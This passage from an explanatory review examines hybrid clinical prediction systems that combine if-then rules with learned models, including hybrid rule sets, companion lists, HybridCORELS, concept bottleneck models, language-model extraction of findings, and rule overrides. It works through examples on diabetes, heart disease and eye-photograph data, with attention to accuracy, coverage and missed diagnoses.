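- If cholesterol is at least 234, a heart scan is not normal and imaging marks at least one major vessel, then heart disease.
- Otherwise, if chest pain is not of type 4 and age is over 40, then no heart disease.

In these records, type 4 means no chest pain, so the last rule clears people over 40 who do have chest pain, even typical angina, unless a positive rule has already caught them. The pattern may well be real in this dataset, since doctors had already referred these patients for heart tests, and those without pain probably had some other worrying sign. In general practice, the rule would be dangerous. The first rule is also odd, because healthy people under 35 often reach a heart rate of 178 during hard exercise. Wang includes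 the model only to show the format and gives no accuracy for it. Still, a cardiologist could quickly spot both problems, and would probably never find the same patterns inside a random forest.

### The coverage and accuracy curve

Developers can vary α₂ to produce a series of hybrids with increasing coverage. Wang and Lin plot each hybrid's accuracy against its coverage, with the black box alone at one end of the curve and the rules alone at the other. Where the curve is flat, the rules can cover more cases without reducing accuracy.

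On some datasets, rules could decide most cases with little or no loss of accuracy. On US census records, where the task is to predict whether somebody earns over $50,000, the black box alone had an accuracy of 85.6%. When two rules decided 71.6% of cases and the black box decided the rest, accuracy was 85.0%, the same 0.6-point loss as in the invented example. On a survey about juvenile delinquency, two rules covered 80% of the children with no loss of accuracy. On data about shopping coupons and police stops, accuracy fell steadily as the rules covered more cases. None of these datasets is clinical. The closest is a set of Yelp reviews of doctors, where the task was to predict whether readers had found a review useful.

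Wang's earlier experiments did include patients. They predicted which diabetic patients would be readmitted to the hospital, using 100,000 records with 34 findings each. The table shows the highest coverage Wang reached without losing accuracy, with three black-box models.

| Data | Random forest | AdaBoost | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juvenile delinquency | 82% | 61% | 78% |
| Credit card default | 91% | 89% | 90% |
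| Criminal reoffending | 82% | 79% | 65% |
| Diabetes readmission | 10% | 26% | 20% |

Results were by far the worst on the clinical dataset. The black boxes were right about only 64% of the diabetic patients, so there may have been few clear cases for rules to find. These figures may also make the method look slightly better than it is, since Wang seems to have picked the highest coverage after scoring the models on the test data. *Hybrid Predictive Models* (2021), the later journal version of Wang and Lin's work, adds an application that predicts cardiovascular disease from real patients' data.

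Letting rules settle more cases can also lower accuracy. Wang built a hybrid to predict which online appeals for help with medical bills would fail. A neural network that used a week of activity on each appeal was 96% accurate. Rules that used only what was known at launch covered 82% of the appeals, and the hybrid was 77% accurate. One rule predicted failure for any appeal that earlier rules had not settled and that launched before the 18th of the month. The rule is easy to read, but it is hard to see why it would be true.

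The curve is also misleading for medicine because accuracy counts a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. The positive rule set was empty in Wang and Lin's census example and in one of Wang's juvenile examples. The easiest way to increase coverage is often to write rules for the larger class, which in most clinics is the healthy patients. If negative rules settled all 600 clear cases in the invented example, all 30 of their errors would be missed diagnoses. If 100 of the 1,000 patients were sick, the rules alone would miss 30% of the sick patients. A hospital should ask for the sensitivity as well as the accuracy at each level of coverage.

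### Companion rule lists

In a hybrid rule set, the developers decide during training which patients get a rule. Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, leave that choice to the user. Their companion rule list has the most accurate rules at the top. For any patient whom a rule covers, the user can take either the rule's answer or the black box's. Each stopping point in the list gives a different hybrid, so a user who wants mostly accuracy can stop after the first rule, and one who wants mostly explanations can go further down.

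The developers don't know where users will stop, so the algorithm tries to make the list good at every stopping point. It maximizes the area under the coverage and accuracy curve, less a small penalty for each rule:

area = ½ × Σ (Aₘ + Aₘ₋₁) × (Tₘ − Tₘ₋₁)

Tₘ is the coverage of the first m rules, Aₘ is the accuracy of the hybrid that uses them, and A₀ is the accuracy of the black box alone. Suppose a second rule in the invented example covers the remaining 400 patients and gets 70% of them right. Accuracy is then 89.6% with no rules, 89.0% at 60% coverage and 85.0% at full coverage, and the area is 0.884.

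Pan and colleagues compared their lists with two other kinds of rule list, which were trained without taking the black box into account. One of the eight datasets was medical, with 1,151 records of measurements from eye photographs for detecting damage caused by diabetes. With a random forest as the black box, the area on this dataset was 0.688 for their lists, against 0.682 and 0.669 for the others. This is a small advantage, since the scores varied by about 0.02 between test folds. The gains were clearer on some of the larger datasets.

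They also surveyed 154 people on how much accuracy they would give up for a rule. Each question showed a rule, a black box and the estimated accuracy of both. About 80% of respondents chose the rule when it lost up to 4% of the black box's accuracy, and roughly another 20% stopped choosing it when the loss reached 5%. At least 30% still preferred the rule at a loss of 25%. By this standard, most people would accept the rules in the 1,000-patient example, which lose about 1% on the patients they cover. But the respondents were mostly computer science and business students, and the questions were about income, credit and reoffending. Doctors choosing between two diagnoses may be much less willing to give up accuracy.

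If clinicians can choose between the rule and the black box for each patient, they could pick whichever answer matches their first impression when the two disagree. The survey could not detect this risk.

### HybridCORELS and its two training orders

Hybrid rule sets and companion lists both rely on a partly random search. In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) found that this makes coverage hard to control. On census income data, the coverage of hybrid rule sets jumped from zero to about 50% at a certain value of the coverage weight. With companion lists on criminal reoffending data, a user who wanted at least 50% coverage would have had to accept about 75% in half of the runs.

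Their method, HybridCORELS, lets developers set a minimum coverage and then finds the best rule list that meets it. It extends CORELS, an earlier algorithm that builds rule lists one rule at a time. For each partial list, the algorithm calculates the lowest error that any longer version could reach, and it skips those versions if that error is already higher than the best list's so far. It can therefore prove that no better list exists, but only for the training data and among the candidate rules. The experiments used at most 300 candidates, with one or two findings each. The search can also be slow, and the researchers limited each run to an hour. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, still call scale an important challenge for exact methods of this kind.

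HybridCORELS comes in two versions, which differ in what the developers train first.

Developers can train the black box first, on all patients, and then have an algorithm fit the rules using its predictions. The algorithm counts the rules' errors on the patients they cover and the black box's errors on the rest, so it can put rules where the black box goes wrong. Hybrid rule sets and companion lists use this order. However, a flexible black box may get nearly all of its own training patients right, so replacing it with rules seems to lose more accuracy than it would on new patients.

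The algorithm fits the rules before the black-box model, assuming that the model will correctly diagnose every patient the rules don't cover, except where patients have identical findings but different diagnoses. The developers then train the black box on all patients, giving those whom no rule covers e^α times as much weight. An error on an uncovered patient therefore counts 2.7 times as much as an error on a covered one when α = 1, and 7.4 times as much when α = 2.

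The order concerns only training. Both versions check a new patient against the rules first and use the black box only if no rule applies.

Each version has an advantage in the 1,000-patient example. With the black box first, the algorithm can compare the rules' 30 errors on the clear cases with the black box's 24. With the rules first, it can use only the rules' error count, but the black box can specialize in the other 400 patients. If that raised its accuracy on them from 80% to 82%, it would get eight more right, and the hybrid's overall accuracy would be 89.8%, compared with 89.6% for the original black box.

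Ferry and colleagues did find gains from specializing. With AdaBoost as the black box, α = 2 improved its test accuracy on the uncovered cases in 93% of the experiments. The largest gain was 2.27 percentage points, but rules covered 95% of people in that experiment, so the whole system gained only about 0.1 percentage points. When few cases were left for the black box, a very high α sometimes made it overfit and perform worse.

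They tested the methods on the records of 6,150 offenders in Florida, 48,842 people in the US census and 203,358 residents of Texas. None of these tasks is clinical. On the census and Texas data, HybridCORELS reached about 70% coverage with no loss of accuracy. The table gives one example of each method from the Texas data, where the task was to predict who has a job and AdaBoost was the black box.

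| Method | Rules | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid rule set | 2 | 64.3% | 72.8% |
| Companion rule list | 5 | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, black box first | 4 | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, rules first | 6 | 70.1% | 74.0% |

The researchers used the test data to pick each method's most accurate model, so the small differences among the last three mean little. On the offender data, some hybrids that applied the rules first were more accurate than the black box alone. One had three rules, 42.7% coverage and 68.1% accuracy.

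### Is there a best level of coverage?

Ferry and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect that some coverage can improve accuracy. They assume that a perfect hybrid exists among the models the algorithm can choose from, and that the developers already know which patients the rules should cover. Let M be the number of training patients, C the coverage, and Hₛ and H꜀ the numbers of possible simple and complex models. The chance that the trained hybrid's error rate is above ε is then at most about

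H꜀ × (C + (1 − C) × e^(−ε))^M + Hₛ × (1 − C + C × e^(−ε))^M

plus two terms that matter only when C is very close to 0 or 1. The first part grows with coverage, because fewer training patients are left to show which complex model is right. The second part shrinks with coverage, because more patients are available for choosing the rules. The sum is therefore smallest somewhere in between, at what the researchers call a sweet spot. A larger family of black boxes moves it toward lower coverage, and more training data moves it toward higher coverage.

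This bound limits the worst-case chance of a large error but does not predict how accurate any particular hybrid will be. The researchers say that it is loose, that its assumptions may not hold in practice, and that the coverage it favors is no guide to the best value in a real application. In their example, the simple models are the roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ small decision trees on 200 yes-or-no findings. A calculation from this example, with a thousand times as many complex models and 50% coverage, shows that it takes about 1,000 patients before the bound on the chance of an error rate above 10% falls below 100%. The bound would therefore be uninformative for the 768 Pima women. Real black boxes come from far larger families, so they would need many more patients.

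Developers therefore have to try several coverage levels on held-out patients to find the best one, as Ferry and colleagues recommend. In their experiments, a clear best level that beat the black box appeared consistently on only one of the three datasets.

### The patients no rule covers

The main weakness of putting rules first is that a black-box model diagnoses the hardest patients. In the invented example, the hybrid makes 110 errors, 80 of them among the 400 patients whom no rule covers. Nearly three-quarters of its errors therefore come without an explanation, in the patients for whom a doctor would most want to check the reasoning.

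One of Pan and colleagues' companion lists, for juvenile delinquency, has the same pattern. Its first rule covered 83.7% of the children, and the rule and the black box were both right for 93.3% of them. For children who reached the later rules, the black box was right only 67% to 71% of the time. The last rule was right for only 52% of the children it covered, so a user who insisted on a readable answer there would have lost a lot of accuracy.

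When no rule covers a patient, the doctor at least learns that the case is not clear. For these patients, Wang suggests applying a post-hoc explanation method to the black box.

Rules can also come after the model and decide the cases where it is unsure. Wielinga and Heyninck (2025), in *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, tested this on five small public datasets, four of them medical. They used the model's prediction if its confidence was above 0.6, and otherwise a prediction from rules learned from the same data. On the heart disease data, this raised the accuracy of a weak model, a support vector machine, from 63.5% to 71.3%, but the rules alone reached 74.3%. In the heart, autism and breast cancer data, every significant gain came where the rules alone already beat the model. Strong models sometimes got worse. The random forest's accuracy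 fell significantly, from 97.4% to 96.1% on autism screening and from 96.4% to 95.5% on breast cancer. Patients who are hard for a good model to classify often seem to be hard for short rules as well.

The explanations need checking too. Wielinga and Heyninck describe a 60-year-old patient whose diagnosis the rules changed from heart disease to no heart disease. The explanation given is that the conditions for "no heart disease" do not hold, which supports the opposite conclusion. They most likely mixed up the two labels in their description, but a doctor reading the explanation couldn't know that.

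The hard cases can also go to a person. Hildt describes a hybrid tool for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in adults that recommends a positive, negative or inconclusive diagnosis. Junior clinicians or specialized nurses can conclude the consultations with a clear result, and senior specialists assess the inconclusive ones. In the United Kingdom, where a shortage of these specialists had led to waits of one to three years, this would give them more time for the patients who need them. Patient C would wait longer than patients A and B, but her answer would come from somebody who can explain it.

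## Learned models that read findings for rules to diagnose

The rules described so far work on numbers already entered in the right field. Much of what doctors know about a patient is in scans, heart tracings and written notes, which an if-then rule cannot use directly. A learned model can turn these into named findings, and explicit criteria can then turn the findings into a diagnosis. This was the second most common arrangement in Ng's count.

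Suppose a doctor's note says that patient A weighs 95 kg, is 1.70 m tall and had a two-hour glucose of 140. A language model extracts the three values, the software calculates a BMI of 32.9, and the diabetes rule applies. The doctor can compare each value with the note and the rule with the guideline, but she cannot see how the model extracted the values. If the note also gave a fasting glucose of 104 and the model extracted that instead of the two-hour value, neither rule would apply, and patient A would be in the gray zone with patient C. The doctor could easily spot this mistake, but only if she checked the value against the note.

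### Grading an eye photograph

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eye doctors grade the damage on an international scale with explicit criteria. If the only sign is microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, the disease is mild. It is severe if the photographs show any one of these and no new vessels have grown:

- more than 20 hemorrhages in each quarter of the retina
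- veins with a beaded look in at least two quarters
- prominent abnormal small vessels in at least one quarter

Cases between mild and severe are moderate, and new vessels make the disease proliferative, the most advanced grade.

A hybrid system can leave the scale unchanged and use a neural network only to find the lesions. The network gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a hemorrhage. The software then groups the pixels above a cutoff into spots, counts the spots in each quarter of the retina, and applies the scale's criteria. The software can also draw the spots on the photograph so that an eye doctor can check them in seconds.

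Small reading errors can change the grade when an eye is close to one of the criteria's cutoffs. If an eye has 22 hemorrhages in each quarter and the network finds 90% of them, the software counts about 20 and grades the eye as moderate. With 40 hemorrhages per quarter, the same detection rate would not change the grade. The system also misses anything outside its list. A tumor in the same photograph would not affect the grade, and the doctor would get no warning that the network had not checked for one. Training also takes more labeling work, because somebody has to mark the individual lesions on many photographs, whereas a network that predicts the grade directly needs only one label per eye.

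### How reading errors add up

If a rule needs four findings, and the model reads each one correctly 95% of the time and independently of the others, it gets all four right only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). With eight findings, it gets them all right 66% of the time. To get all four right 95% of the time, the model would have to read each one correctly 98.7% of the time.

An accuracy of 95% is realistic for a language model reading medical records. In *Incidence and diagnostic yield of repeat imaging–based screening for hepatic arteriovenous malformations*, researchers used OpenAI's o1 model to read the records of people with an inherited disease of the blood vessels. In 66 records that they checked by hand, the model got the patient's earliest liver status right in 60, the latest in 62 and the genetic variant in 65. If the errors were independent, a rule that needed all three items would have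 had correct inputs for about 84% of patients.

A model's errors on different findings usually aren't independent. A blurred photograph or a badly written note tends to spoil several findings at once, which concentrates the errors in fewer patients. If the model reads each of four findings correctly in 95% of patients, it then reads all four correctly in between 81% and 95% of patients.

A wrong finding also doesn't always change the diagnosis, and the form of the rule determines which patients are misdiagnosed. If a rule requires all four findings, the system misses up to 19% of the patients who have them, but a patient with none would be falsely diagnosed only if all four were misread. If any one finding is enough, the system raises a false alarm for up to 19% of the patients who have none. The rule for metabolic syndrome, which requires at least three of five criteria, tolerates wrong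 findings better. With independent errors of 5%, the system would correctly diagnose 99.9% of patients who meet all five criteria, but only 87% of those who meet exactly three.

Developers can check the extracted findings before using them for diagnosis. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a system for children with suspected appendicitis in which a language model extracts the findings and fixed rules reject any value outside plausible clinical limits. A learned classifier then makes the prediction, so the rules check only the inputs. A plausibility check would catch a glucose of 14,000 but not a 140 misread as 104.

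Rules can also do some of the reading. *Who labels best?* tested ways of extracting findings from CT reports on pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A rule-based extractor got 98.5% of the items right, but accuracy is flattering here because most items in such reports are absent. Its F1 score, an average of precision and sensitivity that falls sharply if either one is low, was 0.81, against 0.92 for eight radiologists. When language models took over only the items on which the rules had failed, the median F1 rose to 0.99. A hospital has no reference labels to check the rules against, so it would need another way to find their failures to match that result.

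### Concept bottleneck models

A developer may want named findings but have no written criteria for combining them. A concept bottleneck model learns both steps. One part of the network predicts a score between 0 and 1 for each finding on a list, which researchers call concepts, and a second part predicts the diagnosis from those scores alone. The training loss has a term for each part:

L = L(diagnosis) + λ × [L(concept 1) + … + L(concept k)]

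The smaller λ is, the further the scores can depart from the labels that experts gave the findings in order to improve the diagnosis.

The second part is often a simple weighted sum, so that a clinician can follow it. Suppose a model for referring patients to an eye specialist uses

score = −2 + 1.5 × hemorrhages + 1 × fatty deposits + 3 × new vessels

and converts the score to a probability with the same formula as in the diabetes model. For one photograph, the network gives hemorrhages 0.9, fatty deposits 0.2 and new vessels 0.6. The score is 1.35, and the probability that the patient needs a referral is 79%. The doctor looks at the photograph, sees no new vessels and sets that concept to 0. The probability drops to 39%. An ordinary neural network offers nothing comparable, because a doctor who disagrees with it has no intermediate value to correct.

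*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones, one group at a time, mainly on photographs of birds and other animals. When training included a penalty that limits how much information the concept scores carry, accuracy rose with every group corrected. The simulated corrections were always right, but a busy doctor would sometimes make mistakes.

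### Leakage

The diagnosis can depend on more than the concepts' names suggest. Suppose 100 patients all have hemorrhages and no other finding on the list, and 70 of them need a referral. Someone who knew only the true findings could do no better than refer everyone and be right 70 times. If the model is right 85 times, it must be using something else in the photographs. For example, the network may give hemorrhages a score of 0.95 when an unlisted sign is also present and 0.75 when it isn't. A doctor would read both scores as "hemorrhages present", but the second part of the model can learn to treat them differently.

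Researchers call this concept leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines its size as

Λ = max(A(model) − A(best), 0)

where A(model) is the model's accuracy with its own predicted concepts and A(best) is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that knows only the true concepts. In the example, Λ is 15 percentage points. The definition doesn't suit models with a deliberate extra channel beside the concepts, since these can beat A(best) legitimately. It also misses some leakage, because a model that reads the concepts badly can leak information and still score below A(best).

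Leakage undermines the main advantage of these models. If the doctor correctly confirms the hemorrhages and sets both scores to 1, she erases the difference between 0.95 and 0.75, and accuracy on these patients falls back to 70% at best.

Forcing every concept to be 0 or 1 lets concepts carry much less hidden information, but it lowers accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, the models with yes-or-no concepts started with far lower accuracy than the others and improved more slowly when only a few concepts had been corrected. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead restricts which concepts may influence each other and the diagnosis.

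A longer list of concepts may also help. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a language model to add concepts such as pneumonia and aspiration (food or fluid in the lungs) when diagnosing acute respiratory distress syndrome, a dangerous form of lung failure. The researchers measured how much each predicted concept revealed about the diagnosis beyond what the true concept would, and how much it revealed about the other concepts. They concluded that their model leaked less than an ordinary concept bottleneck model, mainly because its concepts carried less information about each other. That makes sense, since the model gains less from encoding signs of pneumonia in other scores when pneumonia has its own score.

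### Language models joined to written criteria

Radiology reports provide a fairly clean test of whether a language model should apply criteria itself or leave them to a program. In *Accuracy of Large Language Model-based Automatic Calculation*, Bhayana, Jajodia and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches on 284 reports of pelvic MRI scans. Radiologists use a published system, O-RADS, to score the cancer risk of masses on or near the ovaries from features such as solid tissue and fluid content. In one arrangement, GPT-4 received the scoring rules and assigned the score. In the other, it only classified the features, and a fixed formula calculated the score.

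*Hybrid AI Enhances O-RADS MRI Scoring*, a trade-press account, reports that a hybrid of GPT-4 and a formula scored 97% of 173 masses correctly, compared with 90% for GPT-4 alone, or about 5 errors against 17. On reports written before the scoring system existed, the hybrid was right 95% of the time and GPT-4 alone 87%. Where radiologists had given a score in the original report, 88% of their scores were right. The hybrid's remaining errors came mostly from misread features, such as solid tissue. A doctor can see which features produced each score, but can't tell from the score whether the radiologist described the scan correctly, because the model was given only the text of the report.

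*Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases* reports an even larger gain on a related task, choosing which scan to order. Accuracy was at least 42% higher when the language model only named the relevant guideline topic and a fixed table picked the scan than when the model chose the scan directly.

Separating errors in reading the record from errors in applying the criteria takes a more careful experiment. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, built MedDEx, a system for cancer. A language model fills in a fixed list of findings from the patient's record. A program then works out the stage of the cancer and follows the guideline's decision tree, and the model writes up the treatment plan. MedDEx produces a treatment plan rather than a diagnosis, but it divides the work between model and rules in the same way.

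In one test on lung cancer cases, the researchers gave the program and the language model identical findings and the correct stage, and each chose one of nine treatment scenarios. The program agreed with the clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases. The model agreed in 38.3% when given only a list of the scenarios and in 59.5% when also given the guideline's entry rules word for word. Asking it to reason step by step gave 58.3%, and adding nine worked examples lowered that to 35.4%. The gap was widest for cancers that had spread, where the program reached 86.8% and the model at most 52.1%. The reference answer was the scenario that a keyword search found in the clinician's plan, so if a doctor justifiably departed from the guideline, the test would count that as an error by the program.

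The other half of the experiment kept the program's rules fixed and made its inputs worse. The program matched 67.0% of the plans with the full system, but 24.7% when its inputs were a free-text summary and the model's own prediction of the stage.

Even the full system read the records poorly. Its best result for the exact stage, which combines tumor size with spread to lymph nodes and other organs, was 31.9%. The gains varied on two larger sets of guideline questions. One language model's agreement with the guideline's conclusion rose from 83.2% to 96.3% on the first, but its accuracy on the second rose only from 68.8% to 69.7%, because several options often remained after the program finished.

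These models had only seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, helped draft the rules that the program followed. The experiment therefore shows that small models follow a guideline less reliably than a program does, but a leading model might close much of the gap. The program would still be cheaper to run and easier to audit. It gives the same answer every time for the same findings, and MedDEx took 1.1 seconds per case on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 152 for a method in which several copies of a model discuss the case.

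Kim and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis*, compared language models with a logic program on 30 patient records and four mood disorders. Three language models from 2024 diagnosed 7, 8 and 9 of the first ten patients correctly, and all three diagnosed a patient with recurrent depression as having a single episode. The logic program, which a language model drafted from the diagnostic manual and the researchers corrected, got all 30 right. That perfect score means little, because the reference diagnoses came from another logic program that the researchers wrote, though they did check its results against the manual. The symptoms and their durations were also already in structured form, so the study did not test whether a model could extract them from text.

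### When a missing finding counts as a normal one

In *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026) work through the note of a 58-year-old smoker with chest heaviness when he climbs stairs. His troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, is normal. A language model extracts the findings and a second pass checks them against the note. The system gives each finding a weight, so a mild symptom counts less than a severe one. Its rules then rank the possible diagnoses, scoring stable angina at 0.72 and a heart attack at 0.10. If a cardiologist finds the pain atypical and lowers its weight, the angina score falls to 0.55 and the system recommends a treadmill test instead of immediate imaging of the arteries.

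One of the printed rules could cause the program to miss a heart attack. It diagnoses stable angina if the patient has chest pain on exertion and a risk factor, and the program has no record of a raised troponin. The heart attack rule requires a recorded raised troponin. So if the troponin was high but the language model failed to extract it, the program would diagnose stable angina in a patient who may be having a heart attack. The explanation would look complete because every condition in the rule held. Developers can avoid this by requiring a recorded normal troponin, but more patients would then get no diagnosis.

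On a public dataset of symptom descriptions, Fan and colleagues' system ranked the right disease first in 44.8% of cases, compared with 39.0% for GPT-4o alone and 37.4% for the system's rules without weights or probabilities. The dataset's developers generated the descriptions from rules, which probably favors a rule-based system. The researchers describe their system's performance across all their tests as comparable to that of leading language models.

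*The Construction and Application of a Clinical Decision Support System* (Miao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at a hospital in Nanjing in which neural networks extract findings from heart patients' records and a rule engine calculates standard risk scores. One of these, the GRACE score, takes eight inputs, including age, heart rate and changes in the heart tracing. The system shows the doctor the passages in the record that support each preliminary score and prompts her to verify it.

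Before the launch, staff assessed the GRACE score at admission for 68% of patients, and two years later for 96%. For two other scores the rate rose immediately to 100%, because doctors could not continue their work without dealing with the pop-up or giving a reason. These figures measure how often doctors completed the assessment. Without a comparison hospital, it is hard to say how much reading the records contributed. Miao and colleagues do not report how often the preliminary scores were right.

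### A knowledge graph with hard overrides

*Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (Das, 2026) goes further and presents a framework that is not fitted to patients' diagnoses at all. The framework stores medical knowledge as a graph that links findings to diseases. Each link has fixed numbers for how specific the finding is to the disease, how important it is, how strongly its presence supports the diagnosis and how strongly a mismatch counts against it. Specificity runs from 1 for a finding that proves the disease to −0.5 for one that rules it out. Das set the numbers using guidance mainly from the World Health Organization and US and Pan American health agencies.

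For each finding, the program calculates how well the patient matches the textbook picture, from 0 to 1, and adds

support = f(match) × specificity × importance × strength

f(x) = 1 / (1 + 0.05 × e^(−10 × (x − 0.85)))

A hallmark finding (0.85) of major importance (0.75) and strong support (0.8) adds about 0.50 if it matches perfectly and 0.19 if the match is 0.5. Evidence against the disease has its own formula. The program avoids the troponin problem by leaving out unmeasured findings instead of treating them as normal, and it separately reports how much of the important evidence was available.

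Two hard rules can then override the total. If a finding that proves the disease matches at 0.8 or more, the disease's score becomes 1. Otherwise, if a finding that excludes the disease matches at 0.8 or more, the score becomes 0. Unlike a rule that vetoes a learned model's prediction, these overrides correct a score that came from written knowledge, so a clinician can trace both the score and the override.

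Readers can also find errors in a rule they can trace. Das mentions that the graph marks a test for a dengue virus protein as decisive for more than one disease, with a different expected result for each. If the expected result for malaria is negative, the formula would treat a negative dengue test as proof of malaria, and a doctor reading the graph would object at once.

Das tested the framework on six groups of patients. The table compares its F1 scores with those of logistic regression, a simple learned model of the same form as the diabetes formula.

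| Patients | Number | Knowledge graph | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue, virus tests and symptoms | 1,000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Dengue, mainly blood counts | 1,523 | 0.634 | 0.682 |
| Dengue, four blood measurements | 989 | 0.936 | 0.943 |
| Dengue, symptoms and blood counts | 1,018 | 0.917 | 0.993 |
| Malaria | 2,190 | 0.695 | 0.699 |
| Influenza | 4,569 | 0.842 | 0.826 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because Das scored logistic regression on held-out patients and the framework on all patients. The second dengue result is very weak, since the framework's accuracy was 55.8% and calling every patient sick would have given 68.4%. The influenza result depends on laboratory tests that nearly determine the diagnosis by themselves. Without them, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 53.9%.

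The scores also don't measure how well the overrides work. Das got a yes or no for each patient by having a clustering algorithm split each group of patients in two based on four evidence values from the graph, without using the ranking or the overrides. No finding in the six tests had the role of excluding a disease, so the override for that role was never used. A doctor with a single patient has no group to split and would have to rely on the ranking and the overrides, whose accuracy Das did not measure.

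## Rules that check or overrule a learned diagnosis

Rules and a learned model can produce different diagnoses for the same patient, so developers have to decide in advance what the system does when they disagree. Suppose a neural network gives patient A a 35% probability of diabetes and patient C a 55% probability, and the system treats anything above 50% as diabetes. The network then classifies patient A as healthy although she meets the diabetes rule, and patient C as diabetic although neither rule covers her.

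| What the system does | Patient A | Patient C |
|---|---|---|
| Flags predictions that contradict a rule | Healthy (35%), with a warning | Diabetes (55%) |
| Withholds them | No answer | Diabetes (55%) |
| Replaces them with the rule's conclusion | Diabetes | Diabetes (55%) |
| Adds the rules as a vote | Diabetes | Diabetes |
| Uses the rules only when the network's confidence is 60% or less | Healthy, because the network is 65% confident | Diabetes, because no rule is available |
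| Answers only if a rule confirms the prediction | Refers her to a specialist | Refers her to a specialist |

Sirocchi and colleagues mention two more options, which are to show a lower confidence or to call on another learned model.

Only the last design treats patient C differently from a network without rules. With the other designs, her doctor sees no warning and could easily take this to mean that the prediction passed a check. The software should therefore distinguish "the rules agree" from "no rule applies".

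### Withholding and voting on the Pima data

Sirocchi and colleagues tested withholding and voting on the Pima women's data, using the same repeated cross-validation as in their other experiments. Each test compared a small neural network with and without the two diabetes rules.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding contradicted predictions | 76.7% → 77.9% | 60.3% → 64.7% | 69.2% → 69.2% |
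| Adding the rules as a vote | 76.5% → 75.9% | 59.8% → 66.8% | 69.0% → 65.3% |

Withholding removed 5.5% of the predictions, or about 42 of the 768 women. The gains in accuracy and sensitivity were significant, but the system made them by not answering. The network's accuracy over all the women is a weighted average of its accuracy on the answers it kept and on those it withheld:

0.767 = 0.945 × 0.779 + 0.055 × x

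This gives x ≈ 0.56, so the network was right about roughly 24 of the 42 women. Leaving out any group on which a model does worse than its average raises that average. But the number of women who got a correct answer fell from about 589 to about 565. Withholding is still useful if a doctor then examines those 42 women, but the higher accuracy doesn't include the doctor's work or mistakes.

Precision did not change, which suggests that nearly all the withheld predictions were "healthy" predictions for women who, like patient A, met the diabetes rule. About 18 of these women developed diabetes within five years.

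In the voting test, the rules contributed 1 for diabetes, 0 for healthy and 0.5 if neither rule applied. The program added the network's probability and diagnosed diabetes if the total was at least 1. Patient A's total is 1.35 and patient C's is 1.05. Although this is called voting, the rules almost always override the network, which decides only when neither rule applies. The diabetes rule alone brings the total to 1, and a woman who meets the healthy rule would need a network probability of exactly 100% to be diagnosed with diabetes.

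The vote found about 19 more diabetic women and raised about 23 more false alarms. These are almost the same numbers as in the withholding test, so the results of both tests probably depended on the same group of about 42 women. Overruling the network for them is worthwhile if missing a case is at least 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm (24 divided by 18). Most doctors would probably say it is, since a false alarm leads to another blood test.

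The rules' overall accuracy would have been a poor guide to this decision. An override changes the result only when the rules and the network disagree, so a hospital needs to know the rules' accuracy in those cases. The rules covered 35% of the women and were correct for 26%, or about three-quarters of those they covered. They were correct about 80% of the time when the network agreed with them, but only about 44% of the time when it disagreed.

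Developers can move the cutoff of 1, which Sirocchi and colleagues call an arbitrary choice. At 0.8, the network could overrule the healthy rule if its probability of diabetes were at least 80%, and at 1.2 it could overrule the diabetes rule if that probability were below 20%. The formula therefore doesn't support their statement that a cutoff above 1 would limit the network to deciding cases in the gray zone. For a diabetes diagnosis, patient C would need a probability of at least 30% at a cutoff of 0.8 and at least 70% at 1.2.

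When the voting test was repeated with random samples of 200 women, the network alone did significantly worse on every measure than with the full data, while the combined system's performance stayed stable. This is a good argument for using rules where data are limited, as in small hospitals or rare diseases.

### Learned rules that override uncertain predictions

The rules in an override can also come from data. Wielinga and Heyninck, whose system replaces a model's prediction when its confidence is 60% or less, used an algorithm called FOLD-R++ to learn them. It looks for a general rule that fits most patients, then for exceptions to the rule, and then for exceptions to the exceptions. One rule for heart disease went roughly as follows:

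- If a heart scan is normal and the maximum heart rate is above 71, then no heart disease, unless one of seven exceptions applies.
- One exception is that the patient has type 4 chest pain (no pain) and imaging marks at least one major vessel, unless a further exception applies.

Doctors often reason this way, from the usual case to the exceptions. But almost everybody's maximum heart rate is above 71, so the rule clears nearly any patient with a normal scan unless an exception applies. In one case, a support vector machine correctly predicted heart disease, but the rules changed the answer to no heart disease because the patient did not fit an exception. Wielinga and Heyninck explain that this happens when a rule is too general or its exceptions leave out something the model had detected. The patient's doctor would then see a missed diagnosis presented with a logical explanation that looks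 sound.

The system's largest gain, from 57.1% to 87.5% accuracy, was in predicting where proteins are located in *E. coli* bacteria. The researchers list the dataset for this task as one of five medical ones, but it doesn't involve patients. The rules alone scored 95.2% on it, so the hybrid was less accurate than its own rules.

The largest gain on patients was in autism screening, where the rules raised the support vector machine's accuracy from 72.6% to 94.0%. Without the rules, its accuracy and F1 score matched those of a model that gives everybody the more common answer, so it had learned essentially nothing. The rules alone scored 93.4%.

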